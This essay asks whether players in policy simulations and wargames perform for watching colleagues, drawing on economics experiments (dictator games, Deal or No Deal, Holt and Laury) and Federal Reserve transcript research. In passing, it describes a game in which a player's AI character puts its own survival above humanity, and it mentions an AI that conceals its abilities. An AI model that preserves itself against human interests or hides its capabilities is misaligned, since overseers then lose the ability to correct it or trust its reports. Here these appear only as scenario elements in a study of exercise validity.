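# Do role-players in policy simulations perform for an audience rather than decide?

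## What is a policy simulation, and what can its players gain or lose?

A policy simulation is an exercise in which people take roles and make choices about an invented policy problem. A player may act as a president, a general, a rival government or the head of a company, and the problem may be a blockade, an epidemic or an AI system that its makers no longer control. The Pentagon has run such exercises for decades, and AI companies now have their own. Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reported that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other firms were privately gaming out the public and political revolt that might follow a catastrophic AI event.

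Organisers run these exercises partly to prepare the players and partly to find out how people in power would act. Anyone who uses the results as evidence has to assume that choices in the exercise resemble choices in office. But the events are imaginary, while colleagues and often a note-taker are watching, so the players may do some things for the benefit of that audience.

In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, the AI researcher Steven Adler described an exercise in which he played an AI. A dozen people sat around a conference table, including players in the roles of the President of the United States, the President's chief of staff, and the entire AI safety community. The scenario came from *AI 2027*, a forecast in which AI systems that help to build their own successors surpass human abilities by the end of 2027, and a facilitator from the team behind the forecast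 guided the play. Each round lasted 30 minutes and stood for a few months, during which Adler's character grew more capable. Dice rolls determined the character's values, and they made it put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity when the two conflicted.

Adler saw at once that, because he was not a superintelligence, his plans were probably worse than any a real one would devise. Like everyone else at the table, he made decisions that could not harm or enrich anybody, while people with experience in AI and national security watched. He later wrote about the game in public under his own name.

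### Wargames, tabletop exercises and the people who run them

A wargame is a policy simulation with opposing human players, rules, and consequences that follow from the players' moves. Definitions of this kind are fairly recent in political science. *Wargaming for International Relations research* (Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider, 2022) lists human players, a scenario that immerses them, rules that bind them, and outcomes that depend on what they do as requirements. None of these requires a war, so a game about a flood or a trade dispute qualifies. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook* has a looser definition, in which players make decisions, meet some friction and then have to respond to the consequences. The friction can be a live opponent, a shortage of money or a scripted piece of bad news.

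In practice, the category is even looser. Jacquelyn Schneider, one of the three political scientists behind the four-part definition, runs the wargaming programme at the Hoover Institution. She told an interviewer there that hers was a beautiful academic definition that did not match the historical record. Hoover's archive of games includes board games, video games and discussions among officials around a table.

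A tabletop exercise is a shorter policy simulation that consists mainly of discussion, led by a facilitator. *Multimodal Analytics of Cybersecurity Crisis Preparation Exercises* (Borchers et al., 2026) describes its use in cybersecurity training. Small groups work through a complicated scenario under time pressure, the instructor gives every group the same prompts, and each group reports what it would do. The format takes few resources to run and suits both managers and technicians. NATO Allied Command Transformation classes the nearest equivalent, the seminar game, as the least rigid type of wargame because nobody formally rules on what happens next. Players who propose a bad plan in a discussion therefore face only their listeners' opinions, whereas an opponent in a wargame could exploit the plan.

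The control team runs the exercise and decides what results from the players' moves. The Sigma games, a series on Vietnam that American officials played between 1962 and 1967, illustrate its power. According to Schneider, the players in the two 1964 games escalated step by step, while the control team judged how well the bombing worked, whether the North Vietnamese government cared, and what the American public thought. In NATO's handbook, an adjudicator rules on results and a facilitator keeps time and explains the rules, though one person may do both in a small game. In *Article Review 157*, a review of the article by Lin-Greenberg and colleagues, Tecott (2022) warns that adjudicators work fast, in private and with aims of their own, and that they sometimes steer a game in the direction they want.

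The sponsor brings the problem that the game should address, usually pays for the exercise, and reads the report. Schneider says that the writers of modern defence reports have the sponsor in mind and will probably leave out a player's embarrassing outburst.

### Teaching the players and learning from them

In its handbook, NATO Allied Command Transformation divides wargames by purpose. Players in a learning wargame learn from their own decisions, while an analytic wargame is run so that other people can learn from the players' decisions. The organisers of an analytic wargame therefore need research questions and a plan for collecting and analysing data. NATO Allied Command Transformation acknowledges that most games have elements of both.

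Research games and teaching games are built and repeated differently. Schneider's first big research series put 580 players into about 115 teams over three years, because a single session might reflect only who happened to attend. Most games in the US Department of Defense, she says, take place once, or once a year. An organiser who wants to teach doesn't need 115 teams and may have good reason to tilt the game. In Tecott's example, a designer who wants students to leave with a healthier fear that conventional fighting could turn nuclear would make quite different choices from a scholar measuring how cyber attacks affect the risk of nuclear use. An adjudicator with a lesson to teach may also weight the forces to bring it out.

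Treating the results of a teaching game as data causes problems. AI exercises are prone to this because many serve as both training and research. OpenAI's spokesperson told Curi that the company's exercises help it prepare. Adler's fellow players hoped to better understand the dynamics of rapid AI development. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, go further and draw strategic conclusions from 43 sessions of *Intelligence Rising*, a game about AI futures, relying on the experience of its facilitators.

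Wargamers' official position on the external validity of such material, meaning how far its results hold outside the setting that produced them, is modest. NATO's handbook states that wargames do not predict, and that they generate insights for other methods to test. Lin-Greenberg and colleagues likewise recommend games for explaining why an outcome occurred and advise against using them to forecast one. Tecott finds this hard to reconcile with the rest of their case, since a researcher who has learned what causes a behaviour should be better at predicting it. She seems to be right, and using games to explain rather than predict would not remove the problem of the watching colleagues. If a player picked an option because those colleagues would like it, both the explanation and the forecast drawn from the game would be wrong.

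### The people in the room and the people in the story

Every player has two audiences. The real one is the people who see, or later learn, what the player did. In the room, it includes teammates, opponents, the organisers and sometimes a superior. Analysts may watch too, and NATO's handbook recommends at least one or two for each team. Outside the room, the audience includes the sponsor, the readers of the report and in some cases the public. It can also include people decades later, such as the historians who now read what American officials said during a game in 1964.

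The scenario audience is the invented people who watch the character inside the story, such as voters, allies and rivals. Suppose a player acting as president rejects a treaty because the scenario's voters would hate it. That player is doing the job properly, since real presidents think about voters. Now suppose the player rejects it because a retired general across the table would think it weak. The player may well defend the decision with the same speech about voters, but it now reflects who came to the exercise.

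The two audiences are harder to separate in practice than in theory, because imaginary people cannot react. In the Sigma games, the control team decided what the public felt. A player who wanted to win over invented voters therefore had to persuade the real experts on that team, who would remember the argument the next day.

Real audiences differ in scrutiny, meaning how closely they observe a choice and how easily they can trace it to the person who made it. Scrutiny is high in a televised game and low in a secret ballot. Many organisers try to reduce it with a non-attribution rule, under which participants may report what was said but not who said it. This rule protects players from scrutiny by outside readers but not by their teammates, who were present.

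### Performance, and four things that resemble it

Performance is choosing or speaking so as to look good to the real audience, where the player would otherwise have acted differently. A player who enjoys the attention but would have made the same choice with nobody watching is not performing in this sense. Performance doesn't have to be theatrical or even deliberate, and a senior officer who stays silent to avoid looking foolish is also performing. NATO Allied Command Transformation reports that some players refuse to make any decision in a wargame because they fear judgement for making the wrong one, and it tells designers to allow for this as a feature of NATO's culture. It gives no figures, so this is practitioners' experience rather than a measurement.

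A choice in a game can also differ from the real one for reasons other than performance. We can tell these reasons from performance by asking whether the player would choose differently if everyone else left the room and no record existed.

Removing the audience would not make up for a player's ignorance of the role. Adler would have been no closer to superintelligence with no one watching, and a junior analyst playing a central bank governor still would not know what the bank may legally do. This is why NATO's handbook states that players must be qualified and that uninformed ones are of doubtful value.

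Caricature is a little harder to classify. The player knows something of the role but exaggerates it. The man on Adler's left had to represent an entire community of people who disagree with one another, and anyone given such a role has to settle on a few recognisable traits. A player who exaggerates for want of anything better would do so without an audience too, while one who does it because the table is laughing is performing. The same exaggerated hawk could therefore belong under either heading.

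Some players treat the exercise as a contest and look for the move that scores, whether or not any government would make it. They would do this even with nobody watching. Designers cause much of this themselves. *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design*, a designer's notes on a game with several competing factions, describes the difficulty of setting winning conditions. If superintelligence threatens everybody, it makes no sense to award victory for controlling a certain share of the world's data centres. The designer could give each faction its own precise winning conditions and have everyone else lose if the AI wins, but players would then have reason to sabotage each other while keeping the AI in check. Having no winning conditions feels more scientific to the designer, but less satisfying. NATO's handbook says that players must have goals and victory conditions, unless the purpose of the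 game is to see what goals they set themselves.

The remaining reason is low stakes. Stakes are what a person stands to gain or lose by a choice, and in an exercise that is usually very little. Players may gamble, or try an option out of curiosity. NATO's handbook encourages this within limits. It calls a wargame a "safe-to-fail" environment, where players can explore without fear, provided that they still try to make good decisions and explain them afterwards. People take such liberties in private as well, so low stakes alone are not a sign of performance, but they do mean that players lose little by performing.

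### Levitt and List's model

Economists ran into a version of this problem with laboratory games. In a typical one, a volunteer receives ten dollars and may give some of it to a stranger. Many volunteers do, and researchers took this as evidence that people care about fairness. Levitt and List (2007), in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal about the Real World?*, asked how far such generosity would carry over to ordinary life, where no experimenter is taking notes. They wrote down a simple model of a person *i* who has to choose an action:

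U_i(a, v, n, s) = M_i(a, v, n, s) + W_i(a, v)

U is the person's utility, the overall value they place on the choice. The action is *a*, the monetary stakes of the game are *v*, the strength of the social norm or legal rule against the action is *n*, and *s* is scrutiny, or how closely other people are looking. Utility is the sum of W and M. W is the action's effect on the person's wealth, which depends on *a* and *v*. M is the action's moral payoff, a gain or loss that has nothing to do with money. It gets worse with more harm to others (which grows with *v*), a stronger norm against the action, and closer scrutiny. Levitt and List's example is a criminal, who probably suffers more if the arrest is on CNN than if it only goes on his record.

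W does not depend on *n* or *s*, because a dollar buys the same whether or not anybody saw how its owner got it. So scrutiny should make no difference when the choice has no moral side, as in choosing between a stock index and a bond index. When the most profitable action breaks a norm, the model predicts that people will move away from it, and will move further the stronger the norm and the closer the scrutiny.

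M covers more than reputation. Levitt and List point out that travellers tip in restaurants they will never visit again, even when they eat alone, and that they probably tip more on a first date. Conscience explains the tip they leave when alone, and only the extra they leave on a date is performance.

Applying the model to a policy simulation requires a broader definition of W, because a minister who decides whether to shut down a dangerous AI system is not mainly thinking about personal wealth. W can naturally be read to cover everything that depends on the outcome, including lives, security, money and the minister's own job. In an exercise, the stakes, *v*, are close to zero for all of these, and since W depends only on the action and the stakes, W almost disappears. Scrutiny remains, because colleagues are still present, analysts are still writing, and the rules of the game may require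 the player to explain every move. Any real loss a player suffers in an exercise, such as a superior's respect and perhaps a promotion, comes through the audience rather than the invented outcome.

The stakes also affect M, because part of an action's moral cost is the harm it does, and an order that kills imaginary people harms nobody. Conscience therefore also has less influence in an exercise, which could make players more reckless than real leaders while the audience makes them more proper. We cannot tell from the model alone which effect is larger.

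It also matters how quickly the balance between money and fairness shifts with the stakes. Levitt and List expect that money will typically matter more relative to fairness as the sums rise, but they describe the evidence as only partly favourable. When one team raised the amount to be divided from 10 to 100 dollars, the median gift fell from 40 to 20 per cent of the total. Another team compared 10 dollars with 40 and saw no perceptible difference, and a third found that concerns about fairness were important at both low and high stakes. All of these experiments used small sums. Inferring real decisions from an exercise on nuclear war requires far more extrapolation, and Tecott calls it a leap to conclude that players would think as policymakers do when the real decision could destroy cities and kill millions.

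Whether a stake is small also depends on the person. Levitt and List discuss an experiment in Costa Rica in which chief executives proved more trusting and more trustworthy than students. Executives may really be like that, or they may have been more sensitive to being watched, or the sums may have been so small to them that behaving well cost almost nothing. A senior official at a tabletop exercise is in much the same position.

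In the laboratory the norm is to be generous, so scrutiny pushes people towards generosity. In a policy simulation the norm is whatever the people present admire, which might be resolve among officers or caution among AI safety researchers. The model predicts that scrutiny will push players towards that norm, so the direction depends on who took part.

### A worked example

The following numbers are invented and serve only as an illustration. An official in an exercise has to decide whether an AI model that has behaved oddly may go on running or must pause. Judging by outcomes alone, the official thinks that letting it run is better by 10 points. The room disapproves, and its approval favours a pause by 4 points. Let λ be the weight that the official gives to outcomes, from 0 for an outcome that means nothing to 1 for one that is entirely real. The advantage of letting the model run is then

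10λ − 4

and the official lets it run if the result is positive. The table works this out for four situations, with positive numbers in favour of running and negative ones in favour of a pause.

| Situation | Outcomes | Approval | Total | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full weight on outcomes (λ = 1) | +10 | −4 | +6 | Run |
| Ordinary exercise (λ = 0.1) | +1 | −4 | −3 | Pause |
| The same exercise with nobody watching | +1 | 0 | +1 | Run |
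| Immersive exercise (λ = 0.5) | +5 | −4 | +1 | Run |

In every row, the official believes that the AI model should run. In the ordinary exercise, that belief counts for a tenth of its usual weight and disapproval from others in the room counts in full, so the official pauses the model. This is performance as defined above, because with no one else in the room the official would have let the model run even at the low weight. The official need not be lying and may sincerely feel that a pause was the sensible thing to say in that company.

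Immersion is the degree to which players treat the invented situation as real, and it raises λ. In this example, the official chooses as in office once λ passes 0.4, so being only fairly absorbed in the story is enough. How absorbed players of crisis games become is an empirical question. Reducing scrutiny can also change the choice. If anonymity cut the room's pull from 4 points to half a point, the official would let the model run even with λ at 0.1. If the audience instead admired boldness, the same sums would lead a cautious official to let a dangerous model run.

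A second official thinks a pause is better on the merits by 10 points, and the room wants a pause too. This official pauses whether outcomes count at full weight, a tenth of it, or not at all. The wish to please the room does no harm here because it doesn't change the choice. The wish also can't be seen in the record, which has the same entry for both officials even though the first would have done the opposite in office.

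This becomes a problem when organisers count the players' choices. If six of ten players think like the first official and four like the second, all ten will pause. The organisers can truthfully report that the players were unanimous, even though six of them, in office, would have let the model run.

### The pull of what the organisers hope to find

Players may also guess the purpose of the exercise and help it succeed. In *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, the psychiatrist Martin Orne (1962) called the cues that convey an experimenter's hypothesis to participants "demand characteristics". A change in behaviour that results from such guesses is a demand effect. Orne asked some acquaintances for a favour and, when they agreed, told them to do five push-ups. They asked "Why?", while others who were told the same after agreeing to take part in an experiment asked "Where?"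 These informal trials had only three or four people in each group, but they persuaded him that volunteers want to be a "good subject" and will, largely without knowing it, behave in the way that makes the study succeed. In a policy simulation, the cues might be the title, the sponsor's name or a run of news items that all point towards disaster. Orne also suspected that cues work best when they are not too obvious, and that people who become fully aware of what the experimenter expects may try so hard to be honest that they err in the opposite direction.

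## How much does being watched change choices in economic experiments?

Orne's push-up test involved a handful of acquaintances and no money. Economists have since used larger groups and cash payments to measure the effect of an observer, often in the money-sharing game that Levitt and List discussed. It is usually called the dictator game because one volunteer, the "dictator", decides how much to give a stranger, who has to accept it. Dictators may give out of conscience or because they are thinking about who might find out.

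### Hiding the choice from the experimenter

Experimenters used to call such a game anonymous if the two players did not know each other's identity, even though the experimenter knew what each had done. Hoffman, McCabe and colleagues (1991), in *Preferences, Property Rights and Anonymity in Bargaining Games*, suspected that the experimenter's knowledge explained much of the generosity. Dictators might hope for an invitation to the next paid experiment, or might not want a professor to think them greedy. The team therefore designed a "double-blind" game in which nobody, including the experimenter, could find out what each dictator had done. A journal published the study in 1994.

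Each session had 14 dictators in one room and 14 recipients in another. A volunteer acting as monitor handed each dictator an unmarked envelope. Twelve of the envelopes held ten one-dollar bills and ten blank slips of paper, and the other two held twenty blank slips. The dictator opened the envelope inside a large cardboard box at the back of the room, kept any ten of the twenty items, and sealed the rest inside, so all the returned envelopes felt equally thick. The two envelopes without money protected the other dictators, because a recipient who found only blank paper could not tell whether the dictator had kept all the money or there had never been any.

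Choices became much more selfish in the double-blind version of the game. Of the 36 dictators who had money to divide, two-thirds left nothing, 84 per cent left a dollar or less, and two split the money evenly. Only 11 per cent gave three dollars or more, whereas about 20 per cent gave at least four in the ordinary version. One person left nine dollars, which puzzled the researchers. The instructions had used nine dollars as one of two examples, so this dictator may have copied it.

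Hoffman and her colleagues probably overstated their case when they concluded that generosity in these games comes mainly from concern about what other people might think. A third of their dictators gave something even though nobody could ever know, and *Hardnose the Dictator* (Cherry, Shogren and Frykblom, 2002) found some giving in about 40 per cent of cases under complete anonymity. Koch and Normann (2006) ran a version in which the recipients did not even know that they were part of an experiment, and attributed the remaining gifts to purely internal motives. The cardboard box may also have exaggerated the effect, since volunteers who see researchers take such trouble over secrecy could infer that they are supposed to keep the money.

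Gifts also fell without secrecy. In another version, the experimenter could see every choice, but players had won the dictator's role in a quiz on current events, and the instructions said that they had earned it. The researchers also described the division as a seller setting a price. More than a fifth of these dictators gave three or four dollars, but only 4 per cent gave four and nobody gave five. Gifts in the double-blind version were lower still, but the difference was not significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.09). People whose choices were fully observed were almost as selfish as those in the double-blind version once they had a justification that the observer would accept.

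### Letting chance take the blame

The double-blind game shows that observation matters but not what people want observers to think. Andreoni and Bernheim (2009), in *Social Image and the 50–50 Norm*, proposed that people care about fairness to different degrees and also like others to see them as fair. They wanted to explain an odd pattern in dictator games. Many people give exactly half, hardly anyone gives more, and few give just under half. With the prize set at 1, a dictator's overall payoff in their model is

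U = F(1 − x, m) + t·G(x − ½)

Here *x* is the share the dictator gives away, and *m* is the dictator's social image, meaning how fair the audience thinks the dictator is. F is the value of the money kept and the good opinion earned. G measures the fairness of the outcome and is highest at an equal split, and *t* is the weight this dictator puts on fairness. The audience cannot see *t* and has to guess it from *x*.

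If the audience could see how fair-minded each dictator was (*t*), every dictator would give somewhat less than half, fairer people would give more than others, and nobody would have a reason to choose exactly half. When the audience has to guess, a larger gift also improves the giver's image, so people give more. The most fair-minded people stop at exactly half, because giving more is also unfair and that bothers them most. Slightly less fair-minded people would rather give half too than give 45 per cent and look less fair, which produces the gap just below half.

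Andreoni and Bernheim tested this by making it harder for the audience to tell what a dictator had chosen. They recruited 120 students from economics courses at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and gave each pair 20 dollars, which one member, the dictator, was to divide. At the end, everyone in the laboratory learned who the dictators were and how much each recipient got, but chance sometimes set the division instead, and nobody except the dictator could tell when that had happened. In 30 pairs, chance gave the recipient either nothing or the full 20 dollars. In the other 29, it gave either one dollar or 19. Each dictator chose how to divide the money when the probability of chance intervening was 0, 25, 50 and 75 per cent.

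The result was clearest in the group where chance could impose a gift of one dollar. When chance could not intervene, 69 per cent of these dictators split the money equally, 17 per cent kept everything, and one person gave a dollar. When chance decided three times out of four, 48 per cent gave exactly one dollar and only 34 per cent split equally. One dollar was attractive only because the recipient might blame chance, and in the group where chance imposed zero, nobody gave that amount at any probability. When chance became more likely to decide in the zero group, equal splits became rarer and keeping everything became more common, as the model predicted.

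As a rough estimate, half of the one-dollar group's equal splits were made at least partly for the audience, since about that many disappeared once a selfish choice became hard to trace. The true share may be higher, because an equal split still made dictators look fair even when chance usually decided. But Andreoni and Bernheim deliberately made the audience prominent and studied students in one place, so the proportion may differ elsewhere.

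In related experiments, people also paid to avoid a revealing choice. According to Andreoni and Bernheim, many dictators in work by Dana, Cain and Dawes gave up part of the prize to leave the game, provided the recipient never learned of the game. Players in NATO's wargames who prefer to make no decision may have a similar motive.

Policy simulations often give players this kind of excuse. Dice had settled the values of the AI that Adler played, so the others could infer little about Adler from a ruthless move. A player who has to choose a government's response on the merits doesn't have that excuse. The same person might therefore act quite differently in the two roles without changing their opinion about AI.

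### Risk in front of an audience

Levitt and List's model predicts that scrutiny makes no difference to choices without a moral side, such as how much financial risk to take. *Risky Choice in the Limelight* (Baltussen, van den Assem and van Dolder, 2016) found that scrutiny does change how much risk people take. The study used the game from the television show *Deal or No Deal*, in which a contestant holds a closed case containing an unknown prize. In each round, the contestant opens some of the other cases, ruling out the prizes inside them, and a "banker" then offers to buy the contestant's case. The offers start low and usually improve, so a contestant who accepts early gives up expected winnings for certainty.

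The version of the study in van Dolder's thesis describes two experiments with students in Rotterdam. Prizes ranged from one cent to 500 euros and averaged about 39 euros. In the first experiment, 40 students played at private computer terminals and 40 played on a lit stage in a lecture theatre, with cameras, a popular lecturer as host and an audience that could shout advice. Both groups faced the same 40 sequences of prizes and offers. The students on stage accepted an offer one round earlier on average (round 6.93 versus 7.93), a statistically significant difference.

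The audience therefore made players more cautious. The researchers estimated the certain sum that a typical player would value as highly as a 50 per cent chance of winning 100 euros. It was about 28 euros on stage and 69 at the private terminals. The chance is worth 50 euros on average, so players were inclined to gamble in private, while on stage they would give up about 22 euros in expected winnings to avoid the risk.

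A second experiment gave weaker support. Players knew in advance exactly how the offers would rise. The average stopping round was 7.55 for the 40 students who played on stage, 7.87 for the 91 who played at terminals, and 8.27 for the 51 who watched others play on stage before playing in private. These raw differences were not significant, but the groups had faced different random sequences. With controls for the prizes, the offers and the risk of going on, the students on stage were again significantly more likely to accept an offer. The corresponding estimates for the 100-euro gamble were about 38 euros on stage, 63 at the terminals and 59 for those who had watched first, so seeing others play does not explain the difference.

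Some economists had expected the opposite, because contestants might take risks to entertain viewers. Van Dolder told the Network for Integrated Behavioural Science that "our subjects found the limelight constraining and anonymity liberating". Anxiety is a plausible reason, since other experiments have linked it to avoiding risk. If anxiety is the cause, the result only partly fits the definition of performance, because a frightened contestant who takes the money would choose differently without an audience but isn't necessarily trying to look good. Asking what a player would do in an empty room therefore detects stage fright as well as performance, and the two would need different remedies.

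Uncertainty about the rules seemed to increase the effect of playing on stage. Players on stage were more averse to losses in the first experiment, where they had only a general idea of how the banker set offers, than in the second, where they knew the formula. Players at terminals showed no such difference. The comparison is imperfect because only half of those who came to the stage sessions in the first experiment got to play, and being chosen may have changed how they felt. But it matters for policy simulations because their players rarely know how the control team will judge a move.

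Players who had been unlucky took more risk than the others, both on stage and in private. An audience may therefore change how cautious people are overall without changing how they respond to events. If so, organisers who compare how players react to good and bad news would get more reliable results than those who report how cautious their players were.

### Imaginary prizes

Money was at stake in all these games, whereas the outcomes in a policy simulation are imaginary. Holt and Laury (2002), in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, measured how much real money changes choices. Each participant made ten choices between two lotteries. The safe lottery paid either $2.00 or $1.60, and the risky one paid either $3.85 or 10 cents. The chance of the higher prize rose from 10 per cent in the first choice to 100 per cent in the last. Someone who cared only about the average payout would take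 the safe lottery four times and then switch, so more safe choices mean more caution.

The participants were 212 students and business school staff at three American universities. They first chose for these small prizes, one of which the researchers paid out. Most then chose again with every prize multiplied by 20, 50 or 90. The larger prizes were sometimes real and sometimes imaginary, and many participants faced both. At 90 times the original level, the safe lottery paid $180 or $144, and the risky one $346.50 or $9. These are the average numbers of safe choices:

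| Size of prizes | Paid in cash | Imaginary |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.2 | not tested |
| 20 times | 6.0 | 4.9 |
| 50 times | 6.8 | 5.1 |
| 90 times | 7.2 | 5.3 |

As real prizes grew, people became much more cautious. At the highest level, a third of them refused any risk of ending up with nine dollars. When the larger prizes were imaginary, people chose much as they had for a few dollars. Among the 93 participants who made both kinds of choice at 20 times the original level, 44 were more cautious with real money, 7 were less cautious and 42 did not change. Only 19 people took part at 50 times the original level, and 18 at 90 times.

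Critics pointed out that everyone who chose for large real prizes had already chosen for small ones, which might have made them more cautious. Harrison and colleagues confirmed that this order inflated the effect of larger prizes. Holt and Laury (2005) therefore recruited 216 new students, most of whom made only one set of choices. Multiplying real prizes by 20 raised the average number of safe choices from 5.7 to 6.7. With imaginary prizes, the average rose only from 5.6 to 5.7, which was not a significant change.

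With the original small prizes, it hardly mattered whether the money was real. Other researchers who compared paid and unpaid answers at modest stakes have also often found little difference. Real and hypothetical choices diverged when the stakes grew. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had defended hypothetical questions on the assumption that people often know how they would behave in a real situation, but Holt and Laury concluded that people typically underestimate how much they will avoid risk when the sums are large.

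This effect runs in the opposite direction from the audience's effect on *Deal or No Deal* players, and it has a different cause, since the experimenters could see the choices in both conditions. For policy simulations, the worrying result is that people responded so little to a larger imaginary number. It gives some reason to doubt that players will become more careful when a scenario writer raises the possible death toll from thousands to millions. That is a long extrapolation, though, because losing a prize is a private disappointment, and an official may well care more about millions of imaginary deaths than a student does about an imaginary 300 dollars.

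### Pictures of eyes and open hints

Several early experiments suggested that a picture of a pair of eyes can change behaviour by making people feel watched, and the idea spread to public campaigns against theft and littering. The evidence that such pictures increase generosity has since weakened. In Nettle et al. (2013), a replication with 118 participants, a picture of eyes made people more likely to give something in a dictator game but did not raise the average gift.

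Stefanie Northover and her colleagues then ran two meta-analyses, which are statistical summaries of many studies. According to the British Psychological Society, one examined the average amount given in 26 experiments with 2,700 participants, and the other examined whether people gave anything at all in 27 experiments with nearly 20,000 participants. Northover cites the resulting 2017 article in *Can Images of Watching Eyes Increase Generosity?*. According to the article's title, artificial surveillance cues do not increase generosity. Four other experiments, reported in *Effect of artificial surveillance cues on reported moral judgment*, found no evidence that such cues changed the moral judgements people reported.

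Nettle (2022), in *Breaking cover on the watching eyes effect*, objects that Northover's team deliberately included only studies run under particular circumstances. He accepts that the effect is fragile in economic games, where researchers first documented it, but thinks it may be real elsewhere. *Do 'watching eyes' influence antisocial behavior?*, a meta-analysis of 15 experiments with 2,035 participants, partly supports him. It found a 35 per cent reduction in antisocial behaviour, so pictures of eyes may deter theft even if they don't increase charitable giving.

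These results are consistent with the envelope experiment. A picture of eyes cannot recognise anyone, remember a choice or mention it to a colleague, so it adds no scrutiny. The pictures' failure to change choices is evidence that people respond to what an observer could do with the information, rather than to eyes by reflex.

Demand effects, the influence of what participants think researchers want, have also turned out small in large samples. Because this influence is hard to observe, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, created it openly so they could measure it. They led some participants to believe the researchers wanted higher choices and others to believe they wanted lower ones. The two groups' choices give bounds between which an uninfluenced choice should lie. Across 11 standard tasks, the bounds averaged 0.13 standard deviations.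 A standard deviation measures how much people's answers vary, so in a hypothetical dictator game where gifts had a standard deviation of $2.50, this would be about 33 cents. The 2017 version of the paper reports about 19,000 participants.

Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, reached a similar result in political science. They repeated five earlier survey experiments with more than 12,000 participants and told some of them what the researchers hoped to find. This barely changed participants' answers. Even offering money for answers that fitted the researchers' expectations did not consistently produce a demand effect.

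One objection is that the participants may not have been paying attention. *Hey, participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019), a post on a statistics blog, discusses this result alongside Gaurav Sood's evidence of how noisy online surveys are. People who skim the question will also skim the hint, so their lack of response tells us little about people who pay attention. The survey design also matters, because a participant usually sees only one version of a question and cannot easily work out which comparison the researchers have in mind, even if willing to help.

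Players in a policy simulation pay attention for hours, know the whole scenario, and often know who paid for the exercise. This makes them more like Orne's volunteers, who had a person in front of them making a request, than like anonymous survey participants. But a senior official has less reason than a student to please a facilitator, and may enjoy proving the organisers wrong. In *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson reviewed the field and concluded that good design is normally enough to deal with the problem. That is reassuring for carefully designed experiments, but many tabletop exercises have no comparison group and open with a briefing on the danger the sponsor worries about.

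### Why an audience sometimes matters and sometimes does not

The large effects come from situations in which an observer could connect a choice to a person. Generosity fell both when the envelope game removed that connection and when the Wisconsin experiment weakened it. In a survey with thousands of anonymous participants, hardly any connection exists, so the researchers' opinions have little effect on participants' choices.

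It also matters who the observer is. Andreoni and Bernheim mention a dictator game by Bohnet and Frey in which both players could identify each other and no dictator kept the whole prize. In their own experiment, between 17 and 30 per cent of dictators kept it all when chance could not intervene, even though the whole laboratory would learn of it. They suggest this may be because Bohnet and Frey's students all took the same course, whereas their own came from many. A selfish choice in front of classmates can have consequences the following week. Officials from one ministry, or AI safety researchers who all know one another, are more like those classmates than like strangers in a laboratory.

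An audience can pull people towards a choice only if they have some idea of what it approves of. In dictator games, the equal split is an obvious answer, but a small change in circumstances can replace it. Hoffman and her colleagues describe earlier experiments by Hoffman and Spitzer in which two people bargained face to face over $14. One of them, the controller, could take $12 if they failed to agree. When the controller was chosen by a coin toss or similar chance procedure, all 12 pairs split the money evenly, so the controller accepted $7 instead of a guaranteed $12. When the controller had won the position in a contest, only 4 of 22 pairs split evenly, and controllers took $12.52 on average. Both groups bargained face to face, but what the other person would regard as reasonable had changed.

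Policy simulations more often resemble the experiments in which being watched had large effects than those in which it had small ones. Players usually sit with people who know their names and will meet them again, and they have to explain their moves aloud. Only some topics have an accepted answer. Most officials will know what their colleagues think of abandoning an ally, but they may have no idea what they are expected to do about an AI system that conceals its abilities. On the AI question, an audience might make players cautious, as it did the *Deal or No Deal* contestants, or it might have no consistent effect. Team decisions reduce outside scrutiny because readers of the simulation's report can't tell which member wanted what, though the other members can.

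The sizes of the laboratory effects do not carry over to policy exercises, since most of the participants were students and the largest single prize was 500 euros. An exercise also combines a real audience with imaginary stakes, two conditions that most of these experiments varied separately. Van Dolder's thesis mentions two studies closer to this combination, in which people had to make risky choices in front of others or justify them, with no real money involved. In Weigold and Schlenker's study, participants showed as much willingness to take risks as they believed observers would approve of. In Vieider's, people who had to account for their choices became less averse to losses, the opposite of what happened on the stage in Rotterdam. Vieider's explanation was that his participants could recognise loss aversion as a bias and did not want others to judge them for it. As the thesis points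 out, people lose nothing by making a choice they don't really prefer when the money is imaginary. The same person might therefore accept a gamble in an exercise to look clear-headed and turn it down with real money at risk.

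## What happens to officials' arguments when their words are recorded?

Most participants in those laboratory experiments were students dividing small sums of money. Two cases involve people closer to the officials that policy simulations portray. In 1993, members of the committee that sets US interest rates learned that a nearly complete record of their private meetings existed, and soon afterwards that the public would be able to read it. In 2010, researchers and a Vietnamese newspaper randomly chose members of Vietnam's National Assembly and created web pages tracking what they said in the chamber. In both cases, outsiders could more easily find out what each official had said, while the officials' jobs and the importance of their decisions stayed the same.

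### The transcripts in the archive

The Federal Open Market Committee sets interest rates for the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Its 19 members meet about eight times a year. Seven are governors based in Washington, including the chairman, and the other twelve are presidents of regional Reserve Banks. All 19 give their views, but only twelve vote at any one meeting.

Staff had taped FOMC meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes. Before recording over a tape, they typed out almost every word and kept a copy. Most members learned that these transcripts existed only in October 1993, when a congressman, Henry Gonzalez, was pressing the Fed to be more open (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018, *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*). Alan Greenspan, the chairman, had told Congress that if members had to worry about publication, the record would become "a sterile set of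 bland pronouncements". The Fed nevertheless agreed to release the old transcripts five years after each meeting, and later promised the same for new ones.

Researchers could therefore compare meetings in which members thought they were speaking privately with later meetings in which they knew outsiders would eventually read every word. The comparison is cleaner than most because the change came as a surprise and had nothing to do with how well the committee's debates were going. It also isolates the effect of an outside record, since members spoke in front of their colleagues in both periods.

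### Fewer challenges to the chairman

Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, were the first to use the episode in this way. They started from a model of members who care what outsiders think of their expertise, and asked whether these members would voice disagreement less often in public than in private. They then compared how often members disagreed aloud with the chairman's proposal before and after the change, in 72 meetings held under Greenspan between 1989 and 1997. Members disagreed less once they knew about the transcripts. In a 2004 version of the work, they reported the same for the "bias", the committee's statement of which way it was leaning on future rates.

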